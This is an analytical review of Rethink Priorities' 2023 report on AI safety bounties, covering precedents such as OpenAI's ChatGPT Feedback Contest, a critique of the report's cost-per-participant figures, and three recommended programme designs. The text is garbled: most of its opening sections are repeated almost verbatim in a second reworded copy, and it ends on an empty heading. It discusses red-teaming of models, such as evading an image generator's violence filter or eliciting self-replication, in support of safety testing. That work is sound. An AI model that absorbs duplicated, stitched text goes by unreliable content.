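# AI Safety Bounties: Rethink Priorities' 2023 Report and the Programmes That Came After

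## What a safety bounty is and what evidence the report had

Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* is a research report by Patrick Levermore on whether paying members of the public to find dangerous behaviour in AI systems would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. Levermore wrote it between January and June 2023, and Rethink Priorities, a think tank that does research for philanthropic funders and similar organisations, published it later that year. He concluded that such programmes are probably worth trialling, at $50,000 to $500,000 each plus one to six months of one person's full-time work, and recommended three designs. He was not confident that bounties would continue to do more good than harm as AI grew more capable. He left it to later research to determine whether a bounty is better than other uses of the same money and staff.

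The idea comes from the bug bounty, a software company's standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws and report them privately. The company first sets a budget and a scope, meaning which systems outsiders may test and how. Some companies put certain domains off limits or forbid tests that disturb daily business. Someone who finds a flaw writes a report describing the flaw, its effect on the application, its severity and the steps to reproduce it. The company pays if its developers can follow those steps and confirm the flaw. Many companies run their programmes through HackerOne, a platform that hosts bug bounties.

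A safety bounty makes the same kind of offer for a different target. Levermore's definition has three parts:

- Participation is open to the public, or to people who have proved themselves in earlier contests. These participants, whom he calls hunters, need no tie to an AI research group.
- Hunters earn a reward, usually money, for the problems they find. They draw no salary.
- Hunters try to get bad behaviour out of the AI model itself. They do not break into its maker's computers.

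Under this definition, a way to get an AI company's chatbot to explain how to make a pathogen would qualify for a safety bounty, while a way to steal customer records from the company's database would fall under a bug bounty. The definition also excludes most red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), because red-teamers usually work on salary or contract. OpenAI paid invited experts this way to probe GPT-4 before its release.

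### Where the idea came from

Miles Brundage and colleagues recommended in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that AI developers pilot "bias and safety bounties". One co-author, J. B. Rubinovitz, had already written about bounties for bias in 2018. They argued that outsiders had little incentive to look for bias and safety problems in AI systems and no formal way to report them, so journalists and civil society groups had done much of the work of exposing bias. They also listed what an organiser would have to settle first, such as how to price problems of different severity, how to judge entries and when to disclose them.

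They also identified differences between AI and software. Security researchers have norms, if not a consensus, about how long to give a company before publicly disclosing a flaw, but AI had no comparable norms. Brundage and colleagues thought a bounty might be worth paying even for the AI faults that have no ready fix, because users benefit from knowing a system's limits. They added that the pool of hunters might be too small to give much assurance.

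Two further works fed into the report. In 2022 Josh Kenway and four co-authors published *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group concerned with unfair and harmful algorithms. Levermore adapted his table of design choices from theirs. Then, in early 2023, Matthew Gray posted *Recommendation* on the LessWrong forum, calling for bug bounties and responsible disclosure for advanced machine-learning systems. As Gray described it, a company would release a chatbot and people on Twitter would compete to make it misbehave. They published their prompts for anyone to copy, and their reward was notoriety instead of cash or better access. The company, for its part, had every temptation to block them. Gray wanted companies to adopt a disclosure policy, a contact address that somebody monitors, and rough guidance on what is worth reporting. (If a chatbot is still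 bad at arithmetic, its maker does not need a list of every pair of numbers it cannot multiply.)

Levermore, already at work on his project, replied under the post with the questions he hoped to answer:

- How subjective can prize criteria be and still draw good work?
- If criteria have to be specific, can anyone specify unsafe behaviour that bears on long-term safety and that existing models do not all show already?
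- How many valuable insights come from the general public, compared with a company's own red team?
- Might hunters generate behaviour that does actual harm?
- What careers do bug bounty winners usually go on to?
- What kind of community could a large bounty scheme support?
- How far would more examples of failure move public and elite opinion about AI safety?

Hardly any data existed on most of these, and he relied heavily on interviews.

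### The interviews and the precedents

The Rethink Priorities report names eleven interviewees. Two worked at OpenAI. Brundage was by then its head of policy research, and Lama Ahmad had organised its ChatGPT Feedback Contest. Another interviewee worked at Anthropic, and Alex Rice was HackerOne's chief technology officer. Hjalmar Wijk came from ARC Evals, a team that ran tests for dangerous capabilities in models (known as evals) and later became METR. The others included Gray, Adam Gleave of the research group FAR AI, and staff of several AI safety and governance organisations. The interviewees knew the subject well, but several had a stake in it. Brundage and Gray had publicly proposed such bounties, and Rice's company sells hosting for bounty programmes. None of the interviewees is listed as a bounty hunter.

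The closest precedent was OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022. Entrants submitted problematic outputs from the newly released chatbot, and an internal panel judged them on three equally weighted criteria: whether an entry helped OpenAI understand harms that could arise in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", whether it was novel or improved OpenAI's understanding of the system, and whether it introduced new ways of gathering feedback from a wider set of people. OpenAI received 1,500 entries and gave 20 winners $500 each in credits for its API, a paid service that lets programmers use its models.

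One researcher, whom Levermore does not name, felt that no entry gave OpenAI's researchers a valuable update. The entries added examples of known classes of problem but revealed no new failure modes, and the contest produced fewer valuable examples than internal red-teaming or independent audits. The researcher mostly blamed the contest's set-up and thought a future contest should require each entrant to submit a set of examples of one specific problem. Levermore also reports advice to spend more time on the prize criteria, which had taken OpenAI's staff roughly two working days.

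This is weak evidence about safety bounties in general. The verdict is one person's, and outsiders could not check it because OpenAI had not published the entries. OpenAI had also spent only a tenth to a hundredth as much time on the contest as on outside red-teaming and auditing of GPT-4. A third of the marks went to ideas for collecting feedback and another third to harms from ordinary use, so the contest may not have been aimed at people trying to extract the worst thing the model could do.

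Twitter's bias bounty is less similar to a safety bounty. In July 2021, Twitter offered bounties to researchers who could identify biases in its image-cropping algorithm (*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, 2021). The programme ran on HackerOne, which gives some support to Rice's view that existing bounty platforms could also host safety bounties, but it provides little evidence about catastrophic risk. Levermore counted Twitter's programme and OpenAI's contest as the only bounties anyone had run for AI harms. More bias bounties exist now, and *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) cites programmes from Bias Buccaneers, Humane Intelligence and the US Department of Defense.

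Levermore had to rely on ordinary software for evidence that bounties are worth their cost. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined the programmes for the Chrome and Firefox web browsers. Over three years, Chrome's programme cost about $580,000 and paid 501 bounties, while Firefox's cost about $570,000 and paid 190, according to the passage reproduced in Threatpost's *Researchers Find Bug Bounty Programs Pay Economic Rewards*. That is roughly $1,160 per bounty for Chrome and $3,000 for Firefox. Bounty hunters reported 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Network Computing reported that Chrome's programme cost $485 a day and Firefox's $658, compared with around $500 for a single developer on a browser security team.

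This is good evidence about browsers. Developers can confirm, count and patch each browser flaw, so anyone can work out a price per flaw. No comparable count of flaws existed for AI models in 2023.

### The claim of one participant per $50

Levermore writes in his summary that bug bounties "attract roughly one participant per $50 of prize money", and he later concludes that bounties seem a cheap way to identify new talent in AI stress-testing. He calculated the figure by dividing HackerOne's payouts in a year by its number of registered accounts. For 2021 he used $57 million and one million accounts, which gives $57 per account. His figures for the previous three years were $142, $63 and $67.

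The first and last figures in that series both have problems. The $142 for 2018 is based on payouts of $23.5 million, but HackerOne's *The 2018 Hacker Report* (2018) gives that sum as the total paid from the platform's launch to December 2017. For 2017 alone, HackerOne (2018) gives $11.7 million, or about $70 per account. The $57 million for 2021 is Levermore's own estimate, as a footnote explains. He took the $230 million that HackerOne had announced as its running total in 2022, subtracted the $100 million it had announced in 2020, and split the remainder between 2021 and 2022, assuming steady growth. But HackerOne (2020) announced the $100 million total with at least half of 2020 left, so the remainder covers well over two years and the estimate for 2021 is probably too high.

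A more serious flaw is that the calculation divides one year's payments by all the accounts ever opened. Dividing all the money ever paid by those accounts gives a higher and fairly stable figure. The table uses the totals above and those in HackerOne's *The 2019 Hacker Report* (2019), *The 2020 Hacker Report* (2020) and *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021).

| Year | Paid in the year | Paid to date | Registered accounts | Year's payout per account | All payouts per account |
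|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $11.7m | $23.5m | 166,000 | $70 | $142 |
| 2018 | $19m | $42m | 300,000 | $63 | $140 |
| 2019 | $40m | $82m | 600,000 | $67 | $137 |
| 2020 | $40m | $122m | 1,000,000 | $40 | $122 |

(The $122 million is the sum of the two preceding figures, and the account numbers are rounded.) By this estimate, a sign-up has cost about $120 to $140 in prize money, which is still cheap but more than double Levermore's figure.

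Not everyone who signs up goes on to test, however. Levermore reports that less than 1% of HackerOne's million accounts had ever earned a cash prize, which means fewer than 10,000 people. His $57 million for a single year works out to $57 per account, but at least $5,700 per paid hunter. The $122 million paid by the end of 2020 works out to more than $12,000 per paid hunter. On these ratios, a prize fund of $100,000 would correspond to two thousand sign-ups by Levermore's figure, but to perhaps eight people who ever found something worth paying for.

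Even among those who get paid, a few people collect a large share of the bounties. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) reanalyses data from 61 HackerOne programmes and from Facebook's own. The 7% of participants who had sold ten or more bugs collected 1,622 bounties, and the other 93% shared 2,523. Trail of Bits is a security consultancy that argues for hiring consultants instead, so it has an interest in this finding, but HackerOne's own numbers look similar. By early 2020, 146 hunters had earned at least $100,000 over their lifetimes, including thirteen who had passed $500,000 and another seven who had passed $1 million. Together they had earned at least $26 million, close to a third of all the money paid by then.

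The $50 figure can support the modest claim that a bounty with a known name and a working platform gets many people to register for little money. It doesn't show what a capable tester costs. It also leaves out the staff who sort through the entries, a real expense given that Trail of Bits reports that only 4–5% of the bugs submitted to the public programmes of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment. The ratio doesn't show that the money brought people in, either, since 85% of HackerOne's hunters said in its 2021 report that they hack to learn and 76% that they do it for money. Levermore compared HackerOne with the ChatGPT contest, at about $7 per entry, but an entry is neither an account nor a paid finding, and OpenAI paid in credits.

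### What Levermore expected a bounty to achieve

He expected four benefits. The first was warning shots, striking examples of AI going wrong that could persuade policymakers to take the risks seriously. His best evidence was Akash Wasil's argument about Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Wasil argued that Sydney's public misbehaviour in early 2023 had done very little harm and had led policymakers to invite AI safety researchers to talk with them. Nobody had been running a bounty on Sydney, so the case shows that such examples can matter, but not whether prize money would produce more of them.

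The second benefit was developing and finding talent, since bounties give people practice at stress-testing and help employers notice them. Wijk tentatively agreed. HackerOne's survey data are some further evidence, as 33% of hunters in the 2021 report said they had used their skills to get a job. I find this the easiest benefit to believe. The concentration of earnings doesn't count against it, because a scheme for finding talent only has to find a few very good people.

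## What a safety bounty is and what evidence the report had

Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* is a report by Patrick Levermore on whether paying members of the public to find dangerous behaviour in AI systems would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. Rethink Priorities is a think tank that does research for philanthropic funders and similar organisations. Levermore wrote the report between January and June 2023, and the think tank published it later that year. He concluded that such programmes are probably worth trialling, at $50,000 to $500,000 each plus one to six months of one person's full-time work, and he recommended three designs. He was not confident that bounties would continue to do more good than harm as AI grew more capable. He did not compare bounties with other uses of the same money and staff, and left that to later research.

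The idea comes from the bug bounty, a software company's standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws and report them privately. The company sets a budget and a scope, meaning which systems outsiders may test and how. Some companies put certain domains off limits or forbid tests that disturb daily business. Someone who finds a flaw writes a report describing the flaw, its effect on the application, its severity and the steps to reproduce it. The company pays if its developers can confirm the flaw by following those steps. Many companies run their programmes through HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties.

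A safety bounty makes the same kind of offer for a different target. Levermore's definition has three parts:

- Participation is open to the public, or to people who have proved themselves in earlier contests. These participants, whom he calls hunters, need no tie to an AI research group.
- Hunters earn a reward, usually money, for the problems they find. They draw no salary.
- Hunters try to get bad behaviour out of the AI model itself. They do not break into its maker's computers.

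Under this definition, a safety bounty covers getting an AI company's chatbot to explain how to make a pathogen, but not stealing customer records from the company's database, which falls under a bug bounty. The definition also leaves out most red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), because red-teamers usually work on salary or contract. OpenAI paid invited experts this way to probe GPT-4 before its release.

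### Where the idea came from

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, recommended that AI developers pilot "bias and safety bounties". Co-author J. B. Rubinovitz had already written about bounties for bias in 2018. Brundage and colleagues argued that outsiders had little incentive to look for bias and safety problems in AI systems and no formal way to report them, so journalists and civil society groups had done much of the work of exposing bias. They also listed what an organiser would have to settle first, such as how much to pay for problems of different severity, how to judge entries and when to disclose them.

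Brundage and colleagues also acknowledged limits to the comparison with software. Security researchers have norms, if not a consensus, about how long to give a company before making a flaw public, and AI had nothing comparable. Some faults in AI systems have no ready fix, but Brundage and colleagues thought a bounty might be worth paying even then, because users benefit from knowing a system's limits. They added that the pool of bounty hunters might be too small to provide much assurance.

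Two further works fed into the report. In 2022 Josh Kenway and four co-authors published *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group concerned with unfair and harmful algorithms. Levermore adapted his table of design choices from theirs. Then, in early 2023, Matthew Gray posted *Recommendation* on the LessWrong forum, calling for bug bounties and responsible disclosure for advanced machine-learning systems. As Gray described it, a company would release a chatbot and people on Twitter would compete to make it misbehave. They published their prompts for anyone to copy, and their reward was notoriety instead of cash or better access. The company, for its part, had a temptation to block them. Gray wanted companies to adopt a disclosure policy, a contact address that somebody monitors, and rough guidance on what is worth reporting. (If a chatbot is still bad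 at arithmetic, its maker does not need a list of every pair of numbers it cannot multiply.)

Levermore, already at work on his project, replied under the post with the questions he hoped to answer:

- How subjective can prize criteria be and still draw good work?
- If criteria have to be specific, can anyone specify unsafe behaviour that bears on long-term safety and that existing models do not all show already?
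- How many valuable insights come from the general public, compared with a company's own red team?
- Might hunters generate behaviour that does actual harm?
- What careers do bug bounty winners usually go on to?
- What kind of community could a large bounty scheme support?
- How far would more examples of failure move public and elite opinion about AI safety?

Hardly any data existed on most of these, and he relied heavily on interviews.

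### The interviews and the precedents

Levermore names eleven interviewees in the Rethink Priorities report. Two worked at OpenAI: Brundage, its head of policy research, and Lama Ahmad, who had organised the company's ChatGPT Feedback Contest. One worked at Anthropic. Alex Rice was HackerOne's chief technology officer, and Hjalmar Wijk came from ARC Evals, a team that ran evals (tests of models for dangerous capabilities) and later became METR. The others included Gray, Adam Gleave of the research group FAR AI, and staff of several AI safety and governance organisations. The interviewees knew the subject well, but several had a stake in it. Brundage and Gray had publicly proposed such bounties, and Rice's company sells hosting for bounty programmes. None of the eleven is described as a bounty hunter.

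The closest precedent was Ahmad's contest, which OpenAI launched in 2022. Entrants sent in problematic outputs from the newly released ChatGPT, and an internal panel judged them on three equally weighted criteria. These were whether an entry helped OpenAI understand harms that could arise in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", whether it was novel or improved OpenAI's understanding of the system, and whether it introduced new ways of gathering feedback from a wider set of people. OpenAI received 1,500 entries and gave 20 winners $500 each in credits for its API, the paid service programmers use to access its models.

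One researcher, whom Levermore does not name, felt that no entry gave OpenAI's researchers a valuable update. The entries added examples of the kinds of problem OpenAI already knew about but revealed no new kinds, and the contest yielded fewer valuable examples than internal red-teaming or independent audits. The researcher mostly blamed the contest's design and thought a future contest should require each entrant to submit a portfolio of examples that all point to one specific problem. Levermore also passes on advice to spend more time on the prize criteria, which had taken OpenAI's staff roughly two working days.

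This is weak evidence about safety bounties in general. The verdict is one person's, and outsiders could not check it because OpenAI had not published the entries. OpenAI had also spent only a tenth to a hundredth as much time on the contest as on outside red-teaming and auditing of GPT-4. It is not clear that OpenAI designed the contest for people trying to elicit the model's worst behaviour, since a third of the marks went to ideas for collecting feedback and another third to harms from ordinary use.

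Twitter's bias bounty is a less similar precedent and has little bearing on catastrophic risk. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) records that in July 2021 Twitter offered bounties to researchers who could identify biases in its image-cropping algorithm. HackerOne hosted the programme, which gives some support to Rice's view that existing platforms could handle safety bounties. Levermore counted Twitter's programme and OpenAI's contest as the only two settings in which anyone had run bounties for AI harms. More bias bounties exist now, and *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) cites programmes from Bias Buccaneers, Humane Intelligence and the US Department of Defense.

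Levermore had to rely on ordinary software for evidence that bounties are worth their cost. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined the programmes for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Over three years, Chrome's cost about $580,000 and paid 501 bounties, while Firefox's cost about $570,000 and paid 190, according to the passage quoted in Threatpost's *Researchers Find Bug Bounty Programs Pay Economic Rewards*. That is roughly $1,160 per bounty for Chrome and $3,000 for Firefox. Bounty hunters accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Network Computing reported that the programmes cost $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, while a single developer on a browser security team cost around $500.

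This is good evidence about browsers. Developers can confirm, count and patch individual browser flaws, so anyone can work out a price per flaw. Levermore had no comparable count for AI models.

### The claim of one participant per $50

Levermore writes in his summary that bug bounties "attract roughly one participant per $50 of prize money". He got this number by dividing a year's payouts on HackerOne by the number of accounts registered there. For 2021, he divided $57 million by one million accounts to get $57 per account. His figures for 2018, 2019 and 2020 were $142, $63 and $67. He later concludes that bounties seem a cheap way to identify new talent in AI stress-testing.

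The first and last figures in that series have problems. The $142 for 2018 is based on payouts of $23.5 million, but HackerOne's *The 2018 Hacker Report* (2018) gives that sum as the total paid from the platform's start to December 2017. It reports $11.7 million for 2017 alone, or about $70 per account. The $57 million for 2021 is Levermore's own estimate, as a footnote explains. He subtracted the $100 million total that HackerOne had announced in 2020 from the $230 million total it had announced in 2022, then split the difference between 2021 and 2022, assuming steady growth. But when HackerOne (2020) announced the $100 million, its latest monthly figure was for April 2020, so the difference covers well over two years and the estimate for 2021 is probably too high.

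A deeper flaw in the calculation is that it divides one year's money by all the accounts ever opened. Dividing all the money ever paid by the same number of accounts gives a higher, fairly stable figure. The table uses the totals above and those in HackerOne's *The 2019 Hacker Report* (2019), *The 2020 Hacker Report* (2020) and *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021). It goes by the year in which hunters earned the money, whereas Levermore mostly went by the year of the report.

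| Year | Paid in the year | Paid to date | Registered accounts | Year's payout per account | All payouts per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $11.7m | $23.5m | 166,000 | $70 | $142 |
| 2018 | $19m | $42m | 300,000 | $63 | $140 |
| 2019 | $40m | $82m | 600,000 | $67 | $137 |
| 2020 | $40m | $122m | 1,000,000 | $40 | $122 |

The $122 million is the 2019 total plus the 2020 payouts. By this calculation, each sign-up corresponds to about $120 to $140 in prize money, which is more than double Levermore's figure but still cheap.

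However, Levermore reports that less than 1% of HackerOne's million accounts had ever earned a cash prize, which means fewer than 10,000 people. Dividing his $57 million among them raises the figure from $57 per sign-up to at least $5,700 per paid hunter, for a single year. Dividing the $122 million gives more than $12,000. A prize fund of $100,000 would therefore correspond to two thousand sign-ups by Levermore's figure, but to at most eight people who had ever earned a prize, based on the $122 million total.

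Even among hunters who earn something, a few people collect a large share of the bounties. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) reworks data from 61 HackerOne programmes and from Facebook's own. The 7% of participants who had sold ten or more bugs collected 1,622 bounties, and the other 93% collected 2,523. Trail of Bits has an interest here, because it is a security consultancy and argues for hiring consultants instead, but HackerOne's own numbers look similar. By early 2020, seven hunters had passed $1 million in lifetime earnings, thirteen more had passed $500,000 and 146 had earned $100,000. Together they had earned at least $26 million, close to a third of all the money paid by then.

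The $50 figure supports only the modest claim that an established bounty platform can get many people to register for little money. It doesn't measure the cost of a capable tester, and it leaves out the cost of staff to sort through the entries. That is a real expense, since Trail of Bits reports that only 4–5% of the bugs submitted to the public programmes of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment. The ratio also doesn't show that the money brought people in. In HackerOne's 2021 report, 85% of hunters said they hack to learn and 76% said they do it for money. Levermore compared HackerOne with the ChatGPT contest, which cost about $7 per entry, but an entry is neither an account nor a paid finding, and OpenAI paid in credits.

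### What Levermore expected a bounty to achieve

He expected four benefits. The first was striking examples of AI going wrong, which could persuade policymakers to take the risks seriously. His best evidence was Akash Wasil's argument about Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Wasil thought Sydney's public misbehaviour in early 2023 had done very little harm and had led policymakers to invite AI safety researchers in to talk. The case shows that such examples can matter, but not whether prize money would produce more of them.

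The report's next benefit is that bounties give people practice at stress-testing and help employers notice talent. Wijk tentatively agreed that this could work for evals. HackerOne's survey data also support it, since 33% of hunters in the 2021 report had used their skills to get a job. This is probably the best supported of the four benefits. The concentration of earnings doesn't weaken the case, because a scheme for finding talent only has to find a few very good people.

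Levermore hoped for only a few new insights into the models themselves, and he thought any single submission was unlikely to make a system safer. Many submissions together might still be useful, because a developer could count which kinds of attack appear most often and work on defending against those first.

Finally, he saw bounties as a backup to audits and other expert testing. Salaried testers may have reasons to go easy on their employer, and Gleave thought avoiding those incentives was one of the largest advantages of a bounty. Outsiders may also look in different places. In the Chrome data, Finifter and colleagues counted 31 bounties for bugs that Google's team considered clever or novel, and one hunter's exploit led to a full review of a Chrome component, which exposed several more flaws.

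Even with all four, Levermore expected safety bounties to do less for AI than bug bounties had done for software. A company can often patch a security hole and pay the finder soon afterwards, but fixing a fault in a model may have to wait for the next version. A security hole also usually threatens the company whose software has it, so that company has a reason to pay, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people.

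## How to design a programme: the three recommended models

In the Rethink Priorities report, Levermore treats four choices as the most important in designing a safety bounty: what to pay for, who runs the programme, how much of the AI system bounty hunters may see, and how much to publish afterwards. Most other decisions, such as the size of the prizes and the length of the programme, follow from these. Many of his interviewees saw the prize criteria as a key question.

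### What to pay for

One option is to pay for dangerous capabilities that professional auditors have not found. ARC Evals, for example, tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself. Once auditors publish the limits of what they got a model to do, a bounty can reward anyone who gets it to do more. These precise criteria make large prizes possible, which Levermore expected to attract the most capable people. But the criteria are also demanding, so fewer people can take part. Hunters might also do harm while demonstrating a capability. ARC Evals worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but a hunter testing a model's skill at phishing might email real people. Levermore also worried that such findings would create hype about AI's abilities.

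Alternatively, a developer can name outputs that its model should never produce and pay for examples of them. OpenAI built its image generator DALL-E not to show violence, but a user could try to get around this by asking for a photo of a horse asleep in a pool of red liquid. More people can attempt this kind of task, and each success clearly shows a model departing from its maker's intentions. The findings would help prevent misuse, but Levermore thought they would reveal less about misalignment, the risk that a powerful system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

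A panel can also judge entries against loose criteria, as OpenAI's did in the ChatGPT Feedback Contest. This is easier for a company to organise, because nobody has to define dangerous behaviour in advance. But Levermore gathered from conversations with organisers of AI prizes that subjective criteria make it harder to win the trust of established researchers. Judges who work for the developer may also be biased in its favour. Outsiders are also unlikely to put resources into a contest if winning means only that "these five alignment researchers liked it", a point Joe O'Brien credited to the researcher Mark Xu in an earlier Rethink Priorities study of prizes for AI alignment research.

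Levermore supports the case for precise criteria with a lesson from a 2022 contest run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then the parent of ARC Evals, in which entrants proposed ways to make an AI system report what it actually knows. The contest is mixed evidence. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. Its rule was fairly definite, since a proposal won a prize if it overcame all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. But ARC also admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards, and was still surprised by how many good entries it got. Perhaps researchers will tolerate some vagueness from an organiser they respect.

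Precise criteria can also go wrong. According to *AI safety prizes*, people will exploit badly written win conditions if the prize is large. Using a panel of experts avoids this, but gives the judges more work and may reward entrants for looking good to them.

### Why the criteria determine the prize

Levermore pairs narrow, difficult criteria with high prizes and broad criteria with low prizes, because the easier the criteria are to meet, the more winners the organiser has to pay. If 500 people can each get a chatbot to make up a fact, a $10,000 prize for doing so costs $5 million. If almost nobody can show that a model is able to copy itself across the internet unaided, the organiser can offer $1 million for showing it and will probably pay nothing.

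Google's bug bounty gives some evidence of what bigger prizes achieve. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the six months after the change with the eighteen months before. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and hunters found three more flaws a month in the most sensitive systems. Reports of flaws rated high or critical rose less, by 55%, while the average payment for them more than tripled.

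The number of new hunters joining each month stayed about the same, but a small group of the newcomers found more flaws in their first six months than earlier recruits had. Wang and colleagues cannot rule out other causes, although there was no significant change in two Google programmes that kept their old rewards. This supports Levermore's view that large prizes attract skilled people, but doesn't suggest that they attract more people overall. *Hacking for Good*, an analysis of HackerOne data, estimates the median hunter's price elasticity at 0.1 to 0.2, so a 10% higher reward brings only 1–2% more reports.

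### Who runs it and what hunters can see

Any organiser could use any of these criteria. A lab (an AI developer) can give hunters direct feedback and deeper access to its model, but the programme takes up its staff's time, and the lab controls what becomes public. An independent organisation has fewer conflicts of interest and could cover several labs' models at once, but it needs outside funding and the labs' cooperation. Levermore thought bounties might have to be independent by default, because labs may have too little reason to pay for them.

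A platform such as HackerOne already has the infrastructure, but in 2023 it lacked AI expertise. A government has a better democratic mandate than a company to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Labs may also trust governments more, and Levermore noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised the UK government early or priority access to models. But he expected governments to have less expertise in AI safety than labs or independent researchers.

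The simplest option is to give hunters the same app or API that ordinary customers use. This costs the lab nothing extra and lets it monitor what hunters do, but it limits what they can learn. With deeper access, hunters could fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) or inspect the activity inside it. Levermore expected deeper access to produce better findings but cost more, with some risk that hunters would leak secrets such as the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy. His safeguards include background checks, confidentiality agreements, software that runs hunters' tests without exposing the weights, and a secure room at the lab. Even with these, he thought labs were unlikely to grant deeper access for a bounty.

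He cites Hack the Pentagon as a precedent, describing it as a test of internal servers by specially vetted hunters. But according to the Department of Defense, the 2016 pilot covered five public-facing websites and none of the department's critical networks, so it is a weak precedent for opening up private systems.

### The three models

Levermore combined these options into three recommended programmes. The table gives staff time in FTE months, each equal to one person working full-time for a month.

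| | Evals bounty | Lab contest | Vetted sprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Independent evals group | The lab | Third party, with the lab's consent |
| What wins | A dangerous capability that auditors had not found | Whatever a panel selects under broad criteria | Flexible, and a panel may decide |
| Who takes part | Anyone | Anyone | About 20 vetted hunters |
| Access | Public | Public | Private systems, for a week |
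| Size of each prize | $1,000 to $1m | $100 to $10,000 | Up to $100,000 |
| Expected spending | $500,000 | $50,000 | $260,000 |
| FTE months, as stated | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| FTE months, adding up the parts | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Levermore ranks the evals bounty highest for reducing catastrophic risk. People who work on AI safety can set it up without waiting for a lab, and its findings are directly useful to researchers because they reveal previously unknown capabilities. He also expects its precise criteria and high prizes to attract the best bounty hunters. Lower tiers would offer smaller prizes for demonstrating capabilities that ARC Evals already knew a model had but that are hard to elicit. The winners of these prizes may have a talent for evals work.

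This model would fail with poor criteria, and good ones are difficult to write. The organiser also has to decide which criteria are safe to publish. Levermore allows one FTE month for all of this, which seems optimistic. Opposition from a lab could also threaten the programme. Bounty hunters need assurance that they won't lose their accounts for testing, and offering a bounty on a company's AI model without its consent could damage relations between labs and the evals group. Levermore advises approaching the labs first and going ahead without them only if they refuse for reasons other than a reasonable safety concern.

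The lab contest is cheap and has been tried before. A lab invites the public to make its model do things the lab has tried to prevent, such as writing code to hack a website, and a panel rewards the best entries. Levermore liked it as a source of warning shots, which are examples of AI going wrong that are easy for the public to understand. But he expected labs to resist publishing them, which would remove much of the benefit. Vague criteria might also deter the most skilled bounty hunters, and future organisers would learn less from another contest like OpenAI's than from a new kind of programme.

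In the vetted sprint, applicants complete tasks that test their skill at attacking AI systems. The organiser checks finalists for criminal records and past leaks of confidential information, and about 20 of them spend a week testing a lab's private systems. Levermore thought this smaller, more skilled group would be more likely to find something new. He also hoped the sprint might lead labs to test models during training, when there is still time to change them. However, a leak could end the programme and make labs wary of bounties in general, and the formal application process makes the sprint worse at discovering unknown talent.

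### Checking the costs

Two of the staff-time totals don't match the sum of their parts. For the lab contest, Levermore lists two weeks for publicity and setting up submissions, and two weeks for writing the criteria and judging. That makes about one FTE month, but he gives a total of 1.5. For the vetted sprint, he lists four months for recruitment and background checks, one for developing the tests, and what appears to be another for teaching and working with the participants. That makes six, but he gives a total of four. The range of one to six months in his summary matches the sums of the parts.

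Even the corrected figures may be too low. If the lab contest drew 1,500 entries, as many as OpenAI received, judges who spent the whole two weeks reading would have about three minutes for each entry and no time to write the criteria.

The vetted sprint's $260,000 covers $3,000 per person for travel, lodging and other expenses, plus prizes averaging $10,000. Levermore also says Hack the Pentagon cost about $75,000, but that was only the hunters' share. The total contract cost was $150,000, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*. None of his three budgets lists a platform fee.

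The evals bounty's $500,000 is an expected cost, and Levermore estimates that nobody will win a top prize. If somebody won $1 million on top of the expected payouts, the prize bill would triple. An organiser who advertises that prize needs the money in reserve or a funder who has promised to cover it.

The $1 million ceiling has a weak basis. Levermore started from $10 million, which he took to be O'Brien's figure for a pilot prize in alignment research, and divided it by ten because he thought finding a new dangerous capability was worth less than progress on alignment. But the $10 million in O'Brien's Rethink Priorities study is the cost of a whole programme. The prize was $1 million, and O'Brien assumed that running the contest would cost ten times as much. O'Brien spent about 16 hours on the study and called the $1 million roughly "arbitrarily chosen", partly because it was a thousandth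 of the $1 billion that people were then discussing for a full-scale prize.

Levermore's ceiling is therefore the same as O'Brien's pilot prize, $1 million. Dividing that prize by ten would have given $100,000, close to Google's top reward after its 2024 increase. Google's reward was large enough to attract some very productive newcomers to a security programme, but the same sum may not work for evals.

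### Agreeing on a price in advance

Adam Gleave suggested a variant of the lab contest that keeps its broad scope but lets hunters know what they could earn before they decide whether to do the work. It works like a grant application. In Levermore's example, a hunter believes that GPT-4's sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) varies with the user's apparent gender. The hunter proposes to demonstrate this, and the organiser reviews the method and the reasons for doing it. If the organiser thinks the result would be valuable, it names a prize for a successful demonstration.

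This compromise is attractive because the organiser doesn't have to foresee every kind of bad behaviour, and a skilled hunter doesn't have to spend weeks on something the judges may not care about. The two sides still have to agree on what success means. In the sycophancy example, they would need to settle how many prompts to test and how large a difference counts. Someone also has to review every proposal, including those that lead nowhere, and Levermore doesn't estimate how much work that would take.

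### Platforms and incentives

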